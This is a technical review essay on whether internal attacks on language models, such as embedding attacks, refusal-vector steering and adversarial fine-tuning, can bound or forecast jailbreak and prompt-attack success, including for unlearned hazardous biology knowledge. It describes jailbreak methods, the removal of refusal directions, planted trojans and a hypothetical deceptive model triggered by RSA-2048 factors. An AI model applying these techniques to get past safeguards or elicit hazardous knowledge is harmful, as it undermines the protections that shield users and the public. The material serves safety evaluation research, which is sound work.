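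Internal searches are faster, but they also miss the strongest attack. Schwinn and colleagues looked for a single set of added embeddings that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. More embeddings give the attacker more numbers to choose, so the best possible attack should be at least as strong. Yet success against the open model Vicuna fell from 87.1 to 71.2 percent as the number of added embeddings rose. Attacks from the last round of the search also did worse than those from earlier rounds. One likely reason is that the search maximises the probability of a compliant opening to the reply, rather than the probability of a harmful answer. Similarly, a fine-tuning attack with badly chosen settings can make a model look less vulnerable than it is.

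### Relaxation in adversarial training

Mathematicians call this strategy relaxation. They find an upper limit on the answer to a hard problem by allowing extra options that make it easier, then solving the easier problem. For example, a haulier may want to know the greatest value of whole crates that a truck can carry within its weight limit. If the haulier pretends the crates are divisible and loads the most valuable cargo per kilogram first, the total value is at least as high as that of any real load. This works because the haulier can solve the easier problem exactly. Internal attacks relax the search for prompts, but nobody can solve the relaxed problem exactly either, which is why the search gap matters.

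Researchers brought relaxation into AI safety to deal with failures that no search over inputs could find. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops a proposal by Paul Christiano. It describes a deceptive model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A tester can't write that input without factoring the number, but someone may publish the factors after the model's release. Relaxation lets the tester describe the input instead ("a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048") and ask how the model would behave. Christiano required that a tester can easily find a description that exposes a bad model, and that a good model can pass every description without too much difficulty.

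*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed skipping the description and changing the model's activations directly. An adversary called the Surgeon searches for changes that make the model misbehave, and the model is then trained to behave well despite them. In the RSA case, the Surgeon doesn't need the factors, only the change in activations that they would cause. One reader of the proposal doubted that finding the right internal change would be any easier than finding a bad input.

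Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this idea on language models of any size, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They call attacks on activations a relaxation of attacks on inputs, because some internal states correspond to no real input. They hypothesized that failures that are hard to trigger through inputs may be easier to trigger through activations. They wanted models to withstand inputs that developers had failed to foresee, and were not concerned with attackers who had access to activations. An internal stress test on a closed model has the same purpose.

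To test a defence, the researchers planted trojans, which are hidden triggers that cause a set response, in three models: an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They then trained each model further on clean data while attacking either its activations or its inputs (embeddings, in the case of text). On images, training against activation attacks improved a combined measure of ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68 percent more than training against input attacks did. On the text classifier, the advantage was 1.1 percent. With Llama 2, training against activation attacks removed trojans better on one dataset and training against embedding attacks did so on the other, but some versions of both kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched.

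The work by Casper and colleagues supports using activation attacks in training, but it does not test whether they set an upper limit on the success of prompts. It did not test jailbreaks or compare activation attacks with prompts on the same model. Later studies have also mostly focused on defence. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that the activation attacks used in training still cover too narrow a range of behaviour.

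*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gave the first theoretical account of why the defence carries over to prompts. Fu and Wang studied linear transformers, a simplified relative of language models, which learned to predict numbers from examples in the input. An attacker could alter the last few examples. They proved an upper bound on the prediction error under this attack, and the bound falls as the embedding shifts used in training get larger. The inputs in this setting are continuous, so the proof does not address the discreteness of words, which makes real prompts hard to search.

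### Effort and the acceleration factor

Attack success is only half of the comparison, because nearly any safeguard gives way to enough effort. An acceleration factor for attacks can put the two kinds of effort on one scale. For a given model and a given success rate *s*,

A(*s*) = (effort to reach *s* through prompts) / (effort to reach *s* through internals)

Effort can mean computing time, money or queries, as long as both halves of the comparison use the same unit. Suppose an evaluator measures the computing time needed to get each of three invented models to fulfill half of all harmful requests. The last column is the evaluator's forecast of the effort needed with prompts, based on the factor of 100 seen in model A.

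| Model | Effort through internals | True factor | Effort through prompts | Forecast for prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 100 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| B | 2 hours | 200 | 400 hours | 200 hours |
| C | 5 hours | 10 | 50 hours | 500 hours |

C looks like the strongest model and A the weakest under internal attack, but against prompts B is the strongest and C the weakest. The forecast is too low by half for B, an error on the side of caution. For C it is ten times too high, and a company that relied on it would release the most vulnerable of the three models believing it was the safest.

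The internal test still gives a valid limit in all three cases, because prompts take much longer than the minimums of 1, 2 and 5 hours that it implies. An upper limit on what attackers can do requires only that the factor be at least 1 for every model. A forecast requires a factor that stays nearly constant or varies in a way the evaluator can predict. Assuming a constant factor is like the engineers' assumption that heat speeds up failure equally in every unit.

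Published comparisons of effort don't supply such a factor. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that one training attack takes about 128 times as much computation with a search over tokens as with embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues estimate a ratio of about 10,000. The ratios differ partly because the first is based on the shortened token search that developers use in training, whereas a full search can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. Neither ratio compares the two attacks at the same success rate. The factor may also change with the success rate, since prompts may get half of the requests fulfilled with little effort but never reach 90 percent.

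There is weak evidence that the relationship can be steady among closely related models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained several versions of Google's small model Gemma with different settings, and compared how well each resisted embedding attacks during training and a token-search attack afterwards. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that only four models were compared. Predicting one measure from the other is also easiest for versions of one model that differ only in their training settings, and evaluators would want to compare models from different companies.

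### Uninformative limits

Schwinn and colleagues fitted an embedding attack to each request and counted it as successful if it worked at any point along the way. By that measure, it succeeded on at least 99.4 percent of requests for every model they tested. A well-known token-search attack had succeeded on 99 percent of requests against Vicuna and 56 percent against Llama 2. The embedding result is a correct upper limit for both models, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 is much harder to break with prompts.

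Jermyn foresaw that a Surgeon allowed to change anything could make any model, however safe, produce a forbidden word by pushing the last layer's activations towards that word. The proposal therefore restricts the Surgeon to small changes in perhaps a tenth of a layer's activations, and bars it from changing the last few layers. Che and colleagues instead required each attack to work across many requests, so that it could not simply force a particular answer.

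Such restrictions make the result more informative, but they weaken the argument that it bounds weaker attacks. A new prompt may change far more than a tenth of a layer's activations, which puts it outside the set that the restricted Surgeon searches. The same trade-off appears in how Schwinn and colleagues count success. When they counted only the first reply in which an embedding attack triggered compliance, Llama 2 resisted considerably better than the other models, consistent with its greater resistance to token searches. In one case, the success rate was 68.5 percent on this count and 100 percent when every attempt counted. The first count distinguishes the models better, but it doesn't bound the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying.

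## Proofs about internal states that no prompt can produce

An activation attack can put a model into a state that no prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering, one of the simplest activation attacks, almost always does this. They conclude that getting harmful help from a model by steering it is not evidence that prompts could get the same help.

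To steer a model, an attacker adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations of every token at a chosen layer. Researchers usually compute the vector as a difference of means. For refusal, they run harmful and harmless requests through the model, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Removing this vector from the activations makes many models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

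### Isolated points in a continuous space

The activations of one token at one layer are a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 2,000-dimensional space. The same prompt always produces the same points. The number of possible prompts is enormous but finite, because the vocabulary and maximum length are fixed. Prompts can therefore reach only isolated points, with continuous space between them.

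The activations that prompts can produce are like whole numbers on a line. Adding a randomly chosen decimal to 7 has zero chance of giving another whole number, but adding 3 always gives one. Researchers compute steering vectors from the activations of real prompts, so a steering vector might conceivably be more like the 3 than the random decimal, and ruling that out requires a proof.

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that two different prompts almost surely never give their last tokens the same activations. "Almost surely" means with probability one: exceptions can exist, but they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. For prompts *s* and *s′* and weights *θ*, let

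h(*θ*) = ‖r(*s*; *θ*) − r(*s′*; *θ*)‖²

be the squared distance between the two last-token states. Language models consist of operations such as multiplication, exponentials and smooth curves. This makes h a real-analytic function, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. It is therefore enough to find one set of weights that separates the two prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero chance of falling in a set without volume. Each training step then stretches and bends the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into one without. The trained model therefore almost surely keeps the prompts apart too.

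Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none that shared a state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair at the first layer was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the cutoff for a match. They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces a match, then repeats this for each later position. On GPT-2, a small model, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly.

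### From random vectors to hostile ones

Mishra and colleagues replace h with the squared distance between a steered state and the natural state of some other prompt:

g(*θ*) = ‖r′ − (r + *v*)‖²

Here r′ is the natural state, *v* is the steering vector, and r is the state of the steered model just before the attacker adds *v* at the current token. A prompt reproduces the steered state only if g is zero, so the task is again to show that g isn't zero everywhere.

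This is easy for a random vector. If *v* is zero, *g* equals *h*, which Nikolaou and colleagues had already covered.

A difference-of-means vector depends on the weights, so the random case doesn't cover it. But it is a finite sum of activations, so g is still real-analytic, and Mishra and colleagues construct suitable weights for each way two prompts can differ. They assume that each group contains at least two prompts, that the prompts vary in length, and that no position holds the same token throughout a group. Taken literally, the last condition fails for chat models, because the software puts the same markers before and after every request. This is probably harmless, since both groups have the same markers, which cancel out in the subtraction.

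An attacker could also choose a vector deliberately, by calculating the exact difference between a steered state and the state of another prompt. The two states then match at one token, but Mishra and colleagues prove that they almost surely differ at the next, so one fixed vector can't keep the steered model's states the same as a real prompt's for a whole reply.

These proofs require real-analytic activation functions, the curves that a network applies to its numbers between multiplications. The functions in modern language models qualify, according to Nikolaou and colleagues. The proofs also assume perfect arithmetic, but real computers round. In a model with 2,048 activations per token, each stored in 16 bits, one token's activations can take at most 2^32,768 values, or about 10^9,864. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10,000 prompts that are 2,000 tokens long, so some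 of them must share a last-token state. This doesn't show that any prompt reaches a given steered state, but it means that "probability zero" is proved only for an idealised model. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems leave out rounding, and report that their experimental findings also held for a model rounded to four bits.

### The search for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. The recovery program found the original prompt every time from natural activations, but it failed at the first token from steered activations, for every model and every prompt. When they made it pick the nearest token anyway, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the models replied to that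 prompt as they would without steering. Stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to any other prompt.

The failure at the first token is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has processed only one token at that position, so there are only as many natural states as tokens in the vocabulary. The program also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, which leaves out every longer prompt.

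In a second experiment with longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request to Llama 3.2 1B. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered state as the number of examples rose. The request with no examples came closest to that state. Automated prompt optimisation and several other methods also failed to reproduce the steered activations.

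### Near misses and other routes

The theorems rule out a prompt that exactly reproduces the steered internal state, but misuse depends on the model's reply. A model's output probabilities change smoothly with its activations, so a prompt that came close enough to the steered state would get nearly the same reply. The theorems would still hold if the attacker shrank the steering vector a billionfold, even though the model would then behave as if it had not been steered. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can get.

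Some evidence suggests that effective steering moves activations far from their natural states. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with scrambled examples and used steering to restore the right behaviour. They used harmless tasks, putting verbs into the past tense for a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish for a Llama model. For Qwen, the vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median difference between the model's activations on scrambled and correct prompts. For Llama, they were 26 times as large. Vectors of natural size did very little. Even copying in the activations from the correct prompt at the steered layer alone had less than 2 percent of the effect of copying them in at that layer and every later one.

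By this measure, steering is severe overstress. But Shih and colleagues chose settings in which steering had a strong effect, and refusal may work differently from translation.

Other internal changes look much more natural. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to track the state of a puzzle, then altered one part of that state inside the model. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for control edits. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers activations along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. This keeps the model's outputs closer to its natural ones than ordinary steering does, which moves activations in a straight line and takes outputs far from natural. Evaluators could use such methods to stay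 near states that prompts produce, but this restriction would weaken any claim to have found an upper limit.

Prompts can also get the same harmful help without bringing the model close to the steered state, as the experiment with 64 examples shows. Mishra and colleagues show this with a simple attack that fixes the first word of the reply. Llama 3 8B fulfilled 3.8 percent of 572 harmful requests with no attack, 92.8 percent under the simple attack and 99.0 percent under steering. For a version trained to resist activation attacks, the figures were 0, 0 and 91.0 percent. Steering therefore predicted the simple attack's success rate fairly well for the first model and very poorly for the second, though a better prompt attack might have narrowed the gap. Some of these figures may be inflated, because the grader only looked for certain phrases and counted 47.7 percent of requests as fulfilled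 by Gemma 3 1B with no attack at all.

### Unreachable states and cautious limits

An upper limit on misuse remains valid even if internal attacks reach states that no prompt can produce. It only requires the tested attacks to include everything that prompts can do. A cautious evaluator should expect such states, since they provide the safety margin.

Overheating a part in a test puts it in a state that no customer ever will, but the test is still useful if the part fails in the same way as in service. Similarly, steering a model is a useful test if the model complies for the same reason as one that has received a successful prompt. The theorems don't show whether it does, because two different states can lead to compliance through the same mechanism.

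The greater threat to the limit is harmful states that prompts can reach but the internal test misses. In the experiment with 64 examples, the successful prompts moved the model away from the steered states, which is a reason to worry about such misses.

Forecasts of how well a model resists prompts, based on its steering score, are easier to undermine because steering and prompts may overcome refusal through different mechanisms. A developer could then block one and leave the other open, as with the version of Llama 3 8B that resisted the simple attack but not steering. Two models with the same steering score could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist prompts.

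### Answers that the attacker supplies

An attacker with enough control over a model's activations can make it output almost any text, including text that was not in its training data. Success of this kind is clearly an extraneous failure mode.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this on small open models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The targets were random strings of tokens. Fort searched for changes to the embeddings of the first few input tokens that would make the model produce the target exactly. The longest string that the attack could force half of the time followed a simple rule:

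*t*_max = *κa*

where *a* is the number of input tokens whose embeddings the attacker controls and *κ* is a constant for each model. It was about 24 for the smallest model in the Pythia family, with 70 million parameters, and about 128 for one with 1.4 billion. Control of a single embedding in the larger model was therefore enough to dictate some 128 tokens of output. An attacker who could only swap text tokens did far worse. On the smallest Pythia model, it took about eight of them to force one token of output.

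The difference is largely in how much information the attacker can put in. An embedding in the smallest Pythia model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while one token from its vocabulary of 50,304 carries less than 16 bits. The 24 forced tokens contain about 380 bits, so the attacker can encode the whole answer in the embedding and leave the model only to decode it. Fort concluded that restricting users to tokens is itself a powerful defence. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) later showed that up to 1,568 tokens of text can be recovered from one trained input vector.

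Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that common designs can almost always reach any output state if the attacker has a free choice of embeddings. The main step concerns a layer that computes

*y* = *x* + f(LN(*x*))

where LN rescales the input *x* to a limited size, so that f can never add more than some maximum *M*. To hit a chosen target *y*, the attacker needs an *x* that equals *y* − f(LN(*x*)). Whatever *x* is, the right-hand side stays within a distance *M* of *y*. It therefore maps a large enough ball into itself, and a classic theorem by Brouwer guarantees that some point in the ball maps to itself. That point is the required input. The same holds for a stack of such layers.

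To demonstrate this, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which it could not have seen in training. They note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to text prompts. The attacker must also know the output beforehand to force it, so the method can't extract a secret the attacker doesn't have.

Adding embeddings to a model's input can make it state facts it never learned, so a successful attack of this kind doesn't show that unlearning failed. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted how many added embeddings it took to make a model state facts about invented writers. For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen the facts, and 2.95 for a version trained on them. Versions that had then unlearned the facts by one of seven methods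 needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single embedding could also make a model output 150 random characters.

An embedding attack avoids this flaw if it forces only a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is", because the rest of the answer then has to come from the model. Evaluators can also run the same attack on a model that never learned the material and see whether it works just as well. The boundary between supplying an answer and extracting one is not perfectly sharp, since Chen and colleagues think an attacker who knows part of an answer could probably use it to extract the rest.

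### From embeddings back to words

An embedding attack would be more direct evidence of what a prompt could do if the evaluator could convert it into text. The obvious method is to replace each attacked embedding with that of the nearest real token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, after training a single embedding to make a model reason endlessly without answering. On 50 mathematics questions, the embedding made an 8-billion-parameter model run to the limit of 4,000 tokens every time, compared with 2 percent of the time without the attack. When they replaced the embedding with that of the nearest token, the attack usually did no better than before training.

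Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to make the attack work as text. They trained the embedding to tolerate random noise up to ten times the typical spread of the model's own embedding values. In another attempt, they moved it to the nearest real token at regular intervals during training. They also tried other distance measures for finding the nearest token. None of these worked, apparently because the nearest tokens were further away than the attack could tolerate. Most of this evidence comes from one model, and it concerns endless reasoning, not harmful answers.

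A failed conversion does not prove that no prompt would work. The same problem arises when a truckload is planned as if crates could be divided. Rounding each fraction to a whole crate may give a poor or overweight load even when a good load of whole crates exists. Finding that load takes a search that uses whole crates from the start. Token searches do this for prompts. They try only sequences of tokens from the model's vocabulary, and they have jailbroken some models, such as Vicuna, on nearly every request.

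## The direct comparison of internal attacks with held-out prompt attacks

Che and colleagues tested whether internal attacks can stand in for prompt attacks by running both on 74 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. In their main experiment, fine-tuning recovered at least as much suppressed knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. When they compared it with a prompt attack that most of the researchers had never seen, fine-tuning did at least as well less often, and it was generally less successful than a commercial prompt attack.

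### How the comparison worked

An earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, covered only unlearning. For the full study, the researchers used eight methods to make the model forget hazardous biology. Each method used 1,600 passages to forget and up to 1,600 passages of encyclopedia text to retain. Several methods scramble or redirect the activations that dangerous material produces. ELM trains the model to write as if it didn't know the subject. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. The researchers saved eight checkpoints, or snapshots, at even intervals in each training run, which gave them 64 models. They also included a TAR model that its developers had published, for a total of 65.

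Unlearning is easy if the model may forget everything else too, so the researchers gave each model an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

Here 0.25 is the expected result of random guessing on the WMDP-Bio test. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, and half the weight is on a test of long answers, which detects a loss of fluency. The original model's overall score is 0, and a model that lost all its biology knowledge and nothing else would score 1. A method called representation rerouting (RR) cut the biology result from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by only 0.01, so it scored 0.96. TAR cut the biology result almost as far, to 0.28, but it also cut general ability by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

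The researchers ran 11 attacks on every model. Of the five prompt attacks, two used the model's gradients to choose tokens, one searched for added text to which the model would assign a high probability, one had a second language model write and revise the added text, and one was an introduction written by hand. Of the six internal attacks, one altered the embeddings, one altered the activations at one layer, one deleted some weights, and one fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia text ("benign" fine-tuning). The other two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights (full fine-tuning) and the other by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged (LoRA).

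Every attack had to work across all the questions. This stops an attack from forcing particular answers, but it also weakens prompt attacks, since real attackers can tailor every prompt. For example, the attack that uses a second language model normally rewrites each request individually, but the researchers had to make it search for a single ending that they could add to any question.

Che and colleagues use "held-out" prompt attacks as stand-ins for attacks that nobody has foreseen. The attacks are held-out in the sense that nobody used them in fine-tuning the models, but the researchers knew them well, and all were public or made by hand. Two further attacks were private, which made them closer to unforeseen attacks. One came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and was known only to the co-authors affiliated with it. The other, called Cascade, came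 from Haize Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, and works over several turns of conversation.

### The evidence for an upper limit

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the checkpoint of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best internal attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
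| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Prompts raised the scores of the eight unlearned models by 4.5 points on average, and internal attacks raised them by about 34. The RR model gained 2 points from prompts and 40 from an internal attack. An evaluator who tested it only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

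The researchers compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one LoRA and one full, with the best of the five prompt attacks on all 65 models. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 models. It did at least as well as the institute's private prompt attack on 60. The single unfamiliar attack therefore beat fine-tuning on five models, compared with one for the five familiar attacks combined.

One exception in 65 is 1.5 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 8.3 percent. Five exceptions are 7.7 percent, with an interval from 2.5 to 17 percent. Both intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats the 65 models as independent. Eight checkpoints from one training run share a method and training data, so an attack tends to succeed or fail on all of them. If the results for any two checkpoints of the same method had a correlation of 0.5, the 65 models would provide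 about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the upper ends of the intervals would be roughly 25 and 35 percent.

An evaluator who receives a model trained by a new method needs to know how often such methods produce any exceptions. The exception to the main result came from one of eight methods, which gives a confidence interval of 0.3 to 53 percent for the share of methods that produce exceptions. The five exceptions to the institute's attack could have come from as few as one method or as many as five. If they came from five, the interval is 24 to 91 percent. Every method started from the same small model, so these figures don't cover other models. Che and colleagues list this as a limitation and accept that other models may behave differently.

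### How hard the prompts pushed

Prompts seriously test a limit only if they come close to it, and most of these did not. The average gain of 4.5 points may mean that the knowledge was hard to elicit with prompts, or that the searches were weak. For the two gradient-guided searches, the researchers generally reported the mean result of several variants, whereas for fine-tuning they reported the better of two attacks. They also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but dropped both methods because neither worked in their setting.

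Other defences have looked just as strong against prompts until someone searched harder for successful attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did in their retests. Those were defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, not unlearning methods, but the 64-of-65 result did not include a comparable search.

For every method in the table except TAR, the best internal attack scored between 23 and 40 points above the best prompt. A better prompt attack on the RR model would have to gain 40 points instead of 2 to overtake the internal result. Even if prompt searches were several times as productive as these, the internal result would still be an upper limit on prompt attacks for most of the models in the table.

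The original model, which was not among the 65, instead gained five points from prompts and only one from internal attacks, so the supposed upper limit lay four points below what prompts achieved. This is probably because fine-tuning on biology papers mostly undoes suppression, and the original model had none to undo, while a good prompt could still help it make better use of what it knew. Fine-tuning brought the ELM model back to 71 percent, about where the original started, and good prompts might well have taken the fine-tuned model higher. An evaluator would have to combine the two attacks to find out.

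The reversal matters for the most ambitious use of these results, which is to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Casper argues that if a model has a harmful capability, fine-tuning brings it out at least as well as any other method, even when the capability normally only appears in response to an unknown trigger. If so, a closed model's resistance to brief fine-tuning could support such a case.

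Such an argument would concern a model from which fine-tuning recovers very little, and the study has hardly any examples. Among the unlearned models in the table, only TAR fits, and it could barely write. It scored 0.12 on the long-answer test, where Che and colleagues give a random baseline of 0.10. The evidence for the limit comes mainly from models that failed the fine-tuning test badly, but a safety case would need evidence about models that pass it. A small gain also means nothing by itself, since fine-tuning added only one point to the original model's score, which was 71 percent.

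### Models trained to refuse

The researchers repeated the comparison on nine versions of the same Llama model, all trained by others. Eight, including Meta's own release, had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and two of those were among the most jailbreak-resistant open models of the time. The ninth was an "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything. Here attack success means the increase in compliance with harmful requests, as scored by StrongREJECT.

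Fine-tuning outscored the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusal-trained models, but not on the uncensored one, which again had little suppression to remove. Even if the eight models were independent, finding no exceptions among them is consistent with a true exception rate of up to 37 percent.

The internal attacks did not generally exceed Cascade, however, which was the strongest prompt attack in the study. The comparison was uneven because Cascade could hold a conversation, while the internal attacks were limited to a single exchange. But real users can hold conversations too, so an evaluator who reported the single-exchange result as an upper limit would have been wrong about this attacker. Running the conversation on the fine-tuned model would probably give a valid upper limit.

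Models that were more vulnerable to internal tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to Cascade's conversational attacks, though with nine models this correlation is only suggestive. The internal test was somewhat useful for predicting Cascade's results but failed to set an upper bound on them, which is the reverse of what is usually expected.

### The evidence for a forecast

In the unlearning experiments, models that gained more from the embedding attack, the activation attack, weight deletion or benign fine-tuning also tended to gain more from the best of the five prompt attacks. The correlations with the institute's private attack were weaker, and only those for weight deletion and benign fine-tuning were still clear.

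Adversarial fine-tuning gives a better upper bound on how well held-out prompt attacks will work, but a worse prediction. For example, internal attacks raised the RMU model's score by 31 points and the RR model's by 40, which makes RR look like the weaker defence. But prompt attacks raised RMU's score by 8 points and RR's by only 2.

Some of the correlation among attacks may come from measuring success as a gain over the model's own score after unlearning. A checkpoint saved early in training may still have most of its biology knowledge, in which case no attack can add much. Later checkpoints have lost more, so every attack has more to recover. The success of two attacks would therefore correlate even if they exploited unrelated weaknesses. Che and colleagues weighted each model by its unlearning score, which reduces the influence of early checkpoints but does not remove the effect. They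 also warn that their models are not independent, and they do not use the p-values they report for formal hypothesis tests.

In a stricter test, the researchers examined whether internal attacks add anything for an evaluator who has already tried prompts. They used linear regression to predict each model's result under the worst of six prompt attacks, including the institute's, from its results under a few other attacks. They fitted the regression to seven unlearning methods and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each method, and also excluded each prompt attack from the predictors in turn. With four predictors, accuracy was 0.77 using only prompt attacks and 0.83 when internal attacks were allowed.

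The main text labels those two figures *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual results, but the appendix describing the experiment uses R², the share of variation that the formula explains. That share rose from 59 to 69 percent if the figures are correlations, or from 77 to 83 percent if they are R². Both readings fit the improvement of 0.05 to 0.1 that the appendix reports, so the discrepancy affects the starting level more than the gain.

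A more important issue is that the researchers reported the best result over all possible sets of four attacks. Excluding one prompt attack leaves five, which can form only five such sets. Adding six internal attacks raises that to 330. The best of the 330 can't do worse than the best of the original five, because it is chosen from a pool that includes them, and it will tend to do better by luck alone. A fair test would choose the set on some unlearning methods and score it on others. Until someone does that, the gain of 0.05 to 0.1 is best read as an optimistic estimate.

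The same caution applies to the best sets of three. All of the top five contained at least one internal attack, which Che and colleagues take as support for mixing attack types. But with six attacks of each kind, 200 of the 220 possible trios contain at least one internal attack, and five trios drawn at random would each contain one about 60 percent of the time. The paper gives the top five trios' typical prediction errors as 0.045 to 0.047 percent. The models would hardly have differed from one another at that scale, so these figures are almost certainly fractions, meaning errors of 4.5 to 4.7 percentage points. That is as large as the average gain from prompts in the table above.

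When Che and colleagues predicted the result of each prompt attack, instead of only the worst one, adding internal attacks did not consistently improve the predictions. Prompt attacks are so similar that the results of some best predict the results of others. The researchers argue that the experiment understates the value of internal attacks, because a truly new prompt attack might not resemble the known ones. This is a fair point, but a truly new attack might also differ from the internal ones.

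The researchers also checked whether the results carried over to the institute's own test of dual-use biology. The models' scores on this test and WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64. Most internal attacks only weakly accounted for the part of the institute's score that WMDP-Bio did not predict, with weight deletion and benign fine-tuning again the exceptions. The researchers conclude that an internal attack that is informative about other attacks may not be informative about other tasks. This seriously limits what the results can show about the risk of real weapons, because planning an attack differs more from WMDP-Bio than another biology test does.

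### One weakness or several

An engineer would trust the forecast more if internal attacks and prompts broke models in the same way. To look for common causes, Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which searches for a few scores that can roughly reconstruct all 11 attack results for a model. Three such scores, called components, explained 89 percent of the variation. The researchers took this as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, and Casper likewise presented it as some evidence that different attacks use common circuitry.

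Individual prompt attacks correlated with each other at between 0.78 and 0.97. Internal attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with prompt attacks and with each other. In the appendix, the researchers read this as evidence that internal attacks probe weaknesses through different mechanisms than prompt attacks do.

Both findings can hold at once, and an invented example shows how. Suppose that the gains from two fine-tuning attacks vary widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and have no relation to each other or to any other attack. The gains from the nine remaining attacks have a standard deviation of 4 points and correlate with one another at 0.6. The total variance is

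2 × 15² + 9 × 4² = 594

Each fine-tuning attack forms its own component, with a variance of 225. The nine others share a component with a variance of 16 × (1 + 8 × 0.6), or 92.8. Three components then explain 543 of the 594, or 91 percent, even though the fine-tuning results contain no information about prompts. This happens because attacks with large, variable gains dominate the total variance. The calculation Che and colleagues describe centres the results and weights the models, but does not rescale the attacks to a common spread.

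The data look at least partly like this example. The first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Clustering the attacks by similarity placed weight deletion and benign fine-tuning next to the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The biology fine-tuning attacks differed from each other more than prompt attacks differed from activation attacks. For the nine refusal-trained and uncensored models, three components explained 96 percent of the variation, but a high figure is less surprising there because nine models can differ along at most eight independent directions.

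There is therefore a reasonable case that weight deletion and benign fine-tuning share a failure mode with prompt attacks, but a poor one for fine-tuning on biology papers. Even for the first two, the evidence is correlations between total scores, which an equal amount of forgotten material could also produce. Comparing individual questions would give stronger evidence. If weight deletion and a prompt restored the same answers in the same model far more often than their total scores would predict, a common weakness would be the likely explanation.

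### The size of the fine-tuning attack

According to the main text, every fine-tuning attack on the unlearned models took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. But the appendix lists nine configurations, four of which used 400 examples. Three of those four ran for 50 steps. The fourth is listed with 25, but two passes through 400 examples in batches of 16 would also take 50. The other five used 64 examples and at most 16 steps, and the main text's figure of 128 may count 64 examples seen twice.

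The main claim that fine-tuning can undo unlearning within 16 steps largely holds. In one configuration, a single step on 64 passages from biology papers without hazardous content raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Knowledge that returns this quickly was probably still in the model, though ruling out relearning requires a separate check. TAR was the most resistant method, with only one of the nine configurations raising its score by more than 10 points.

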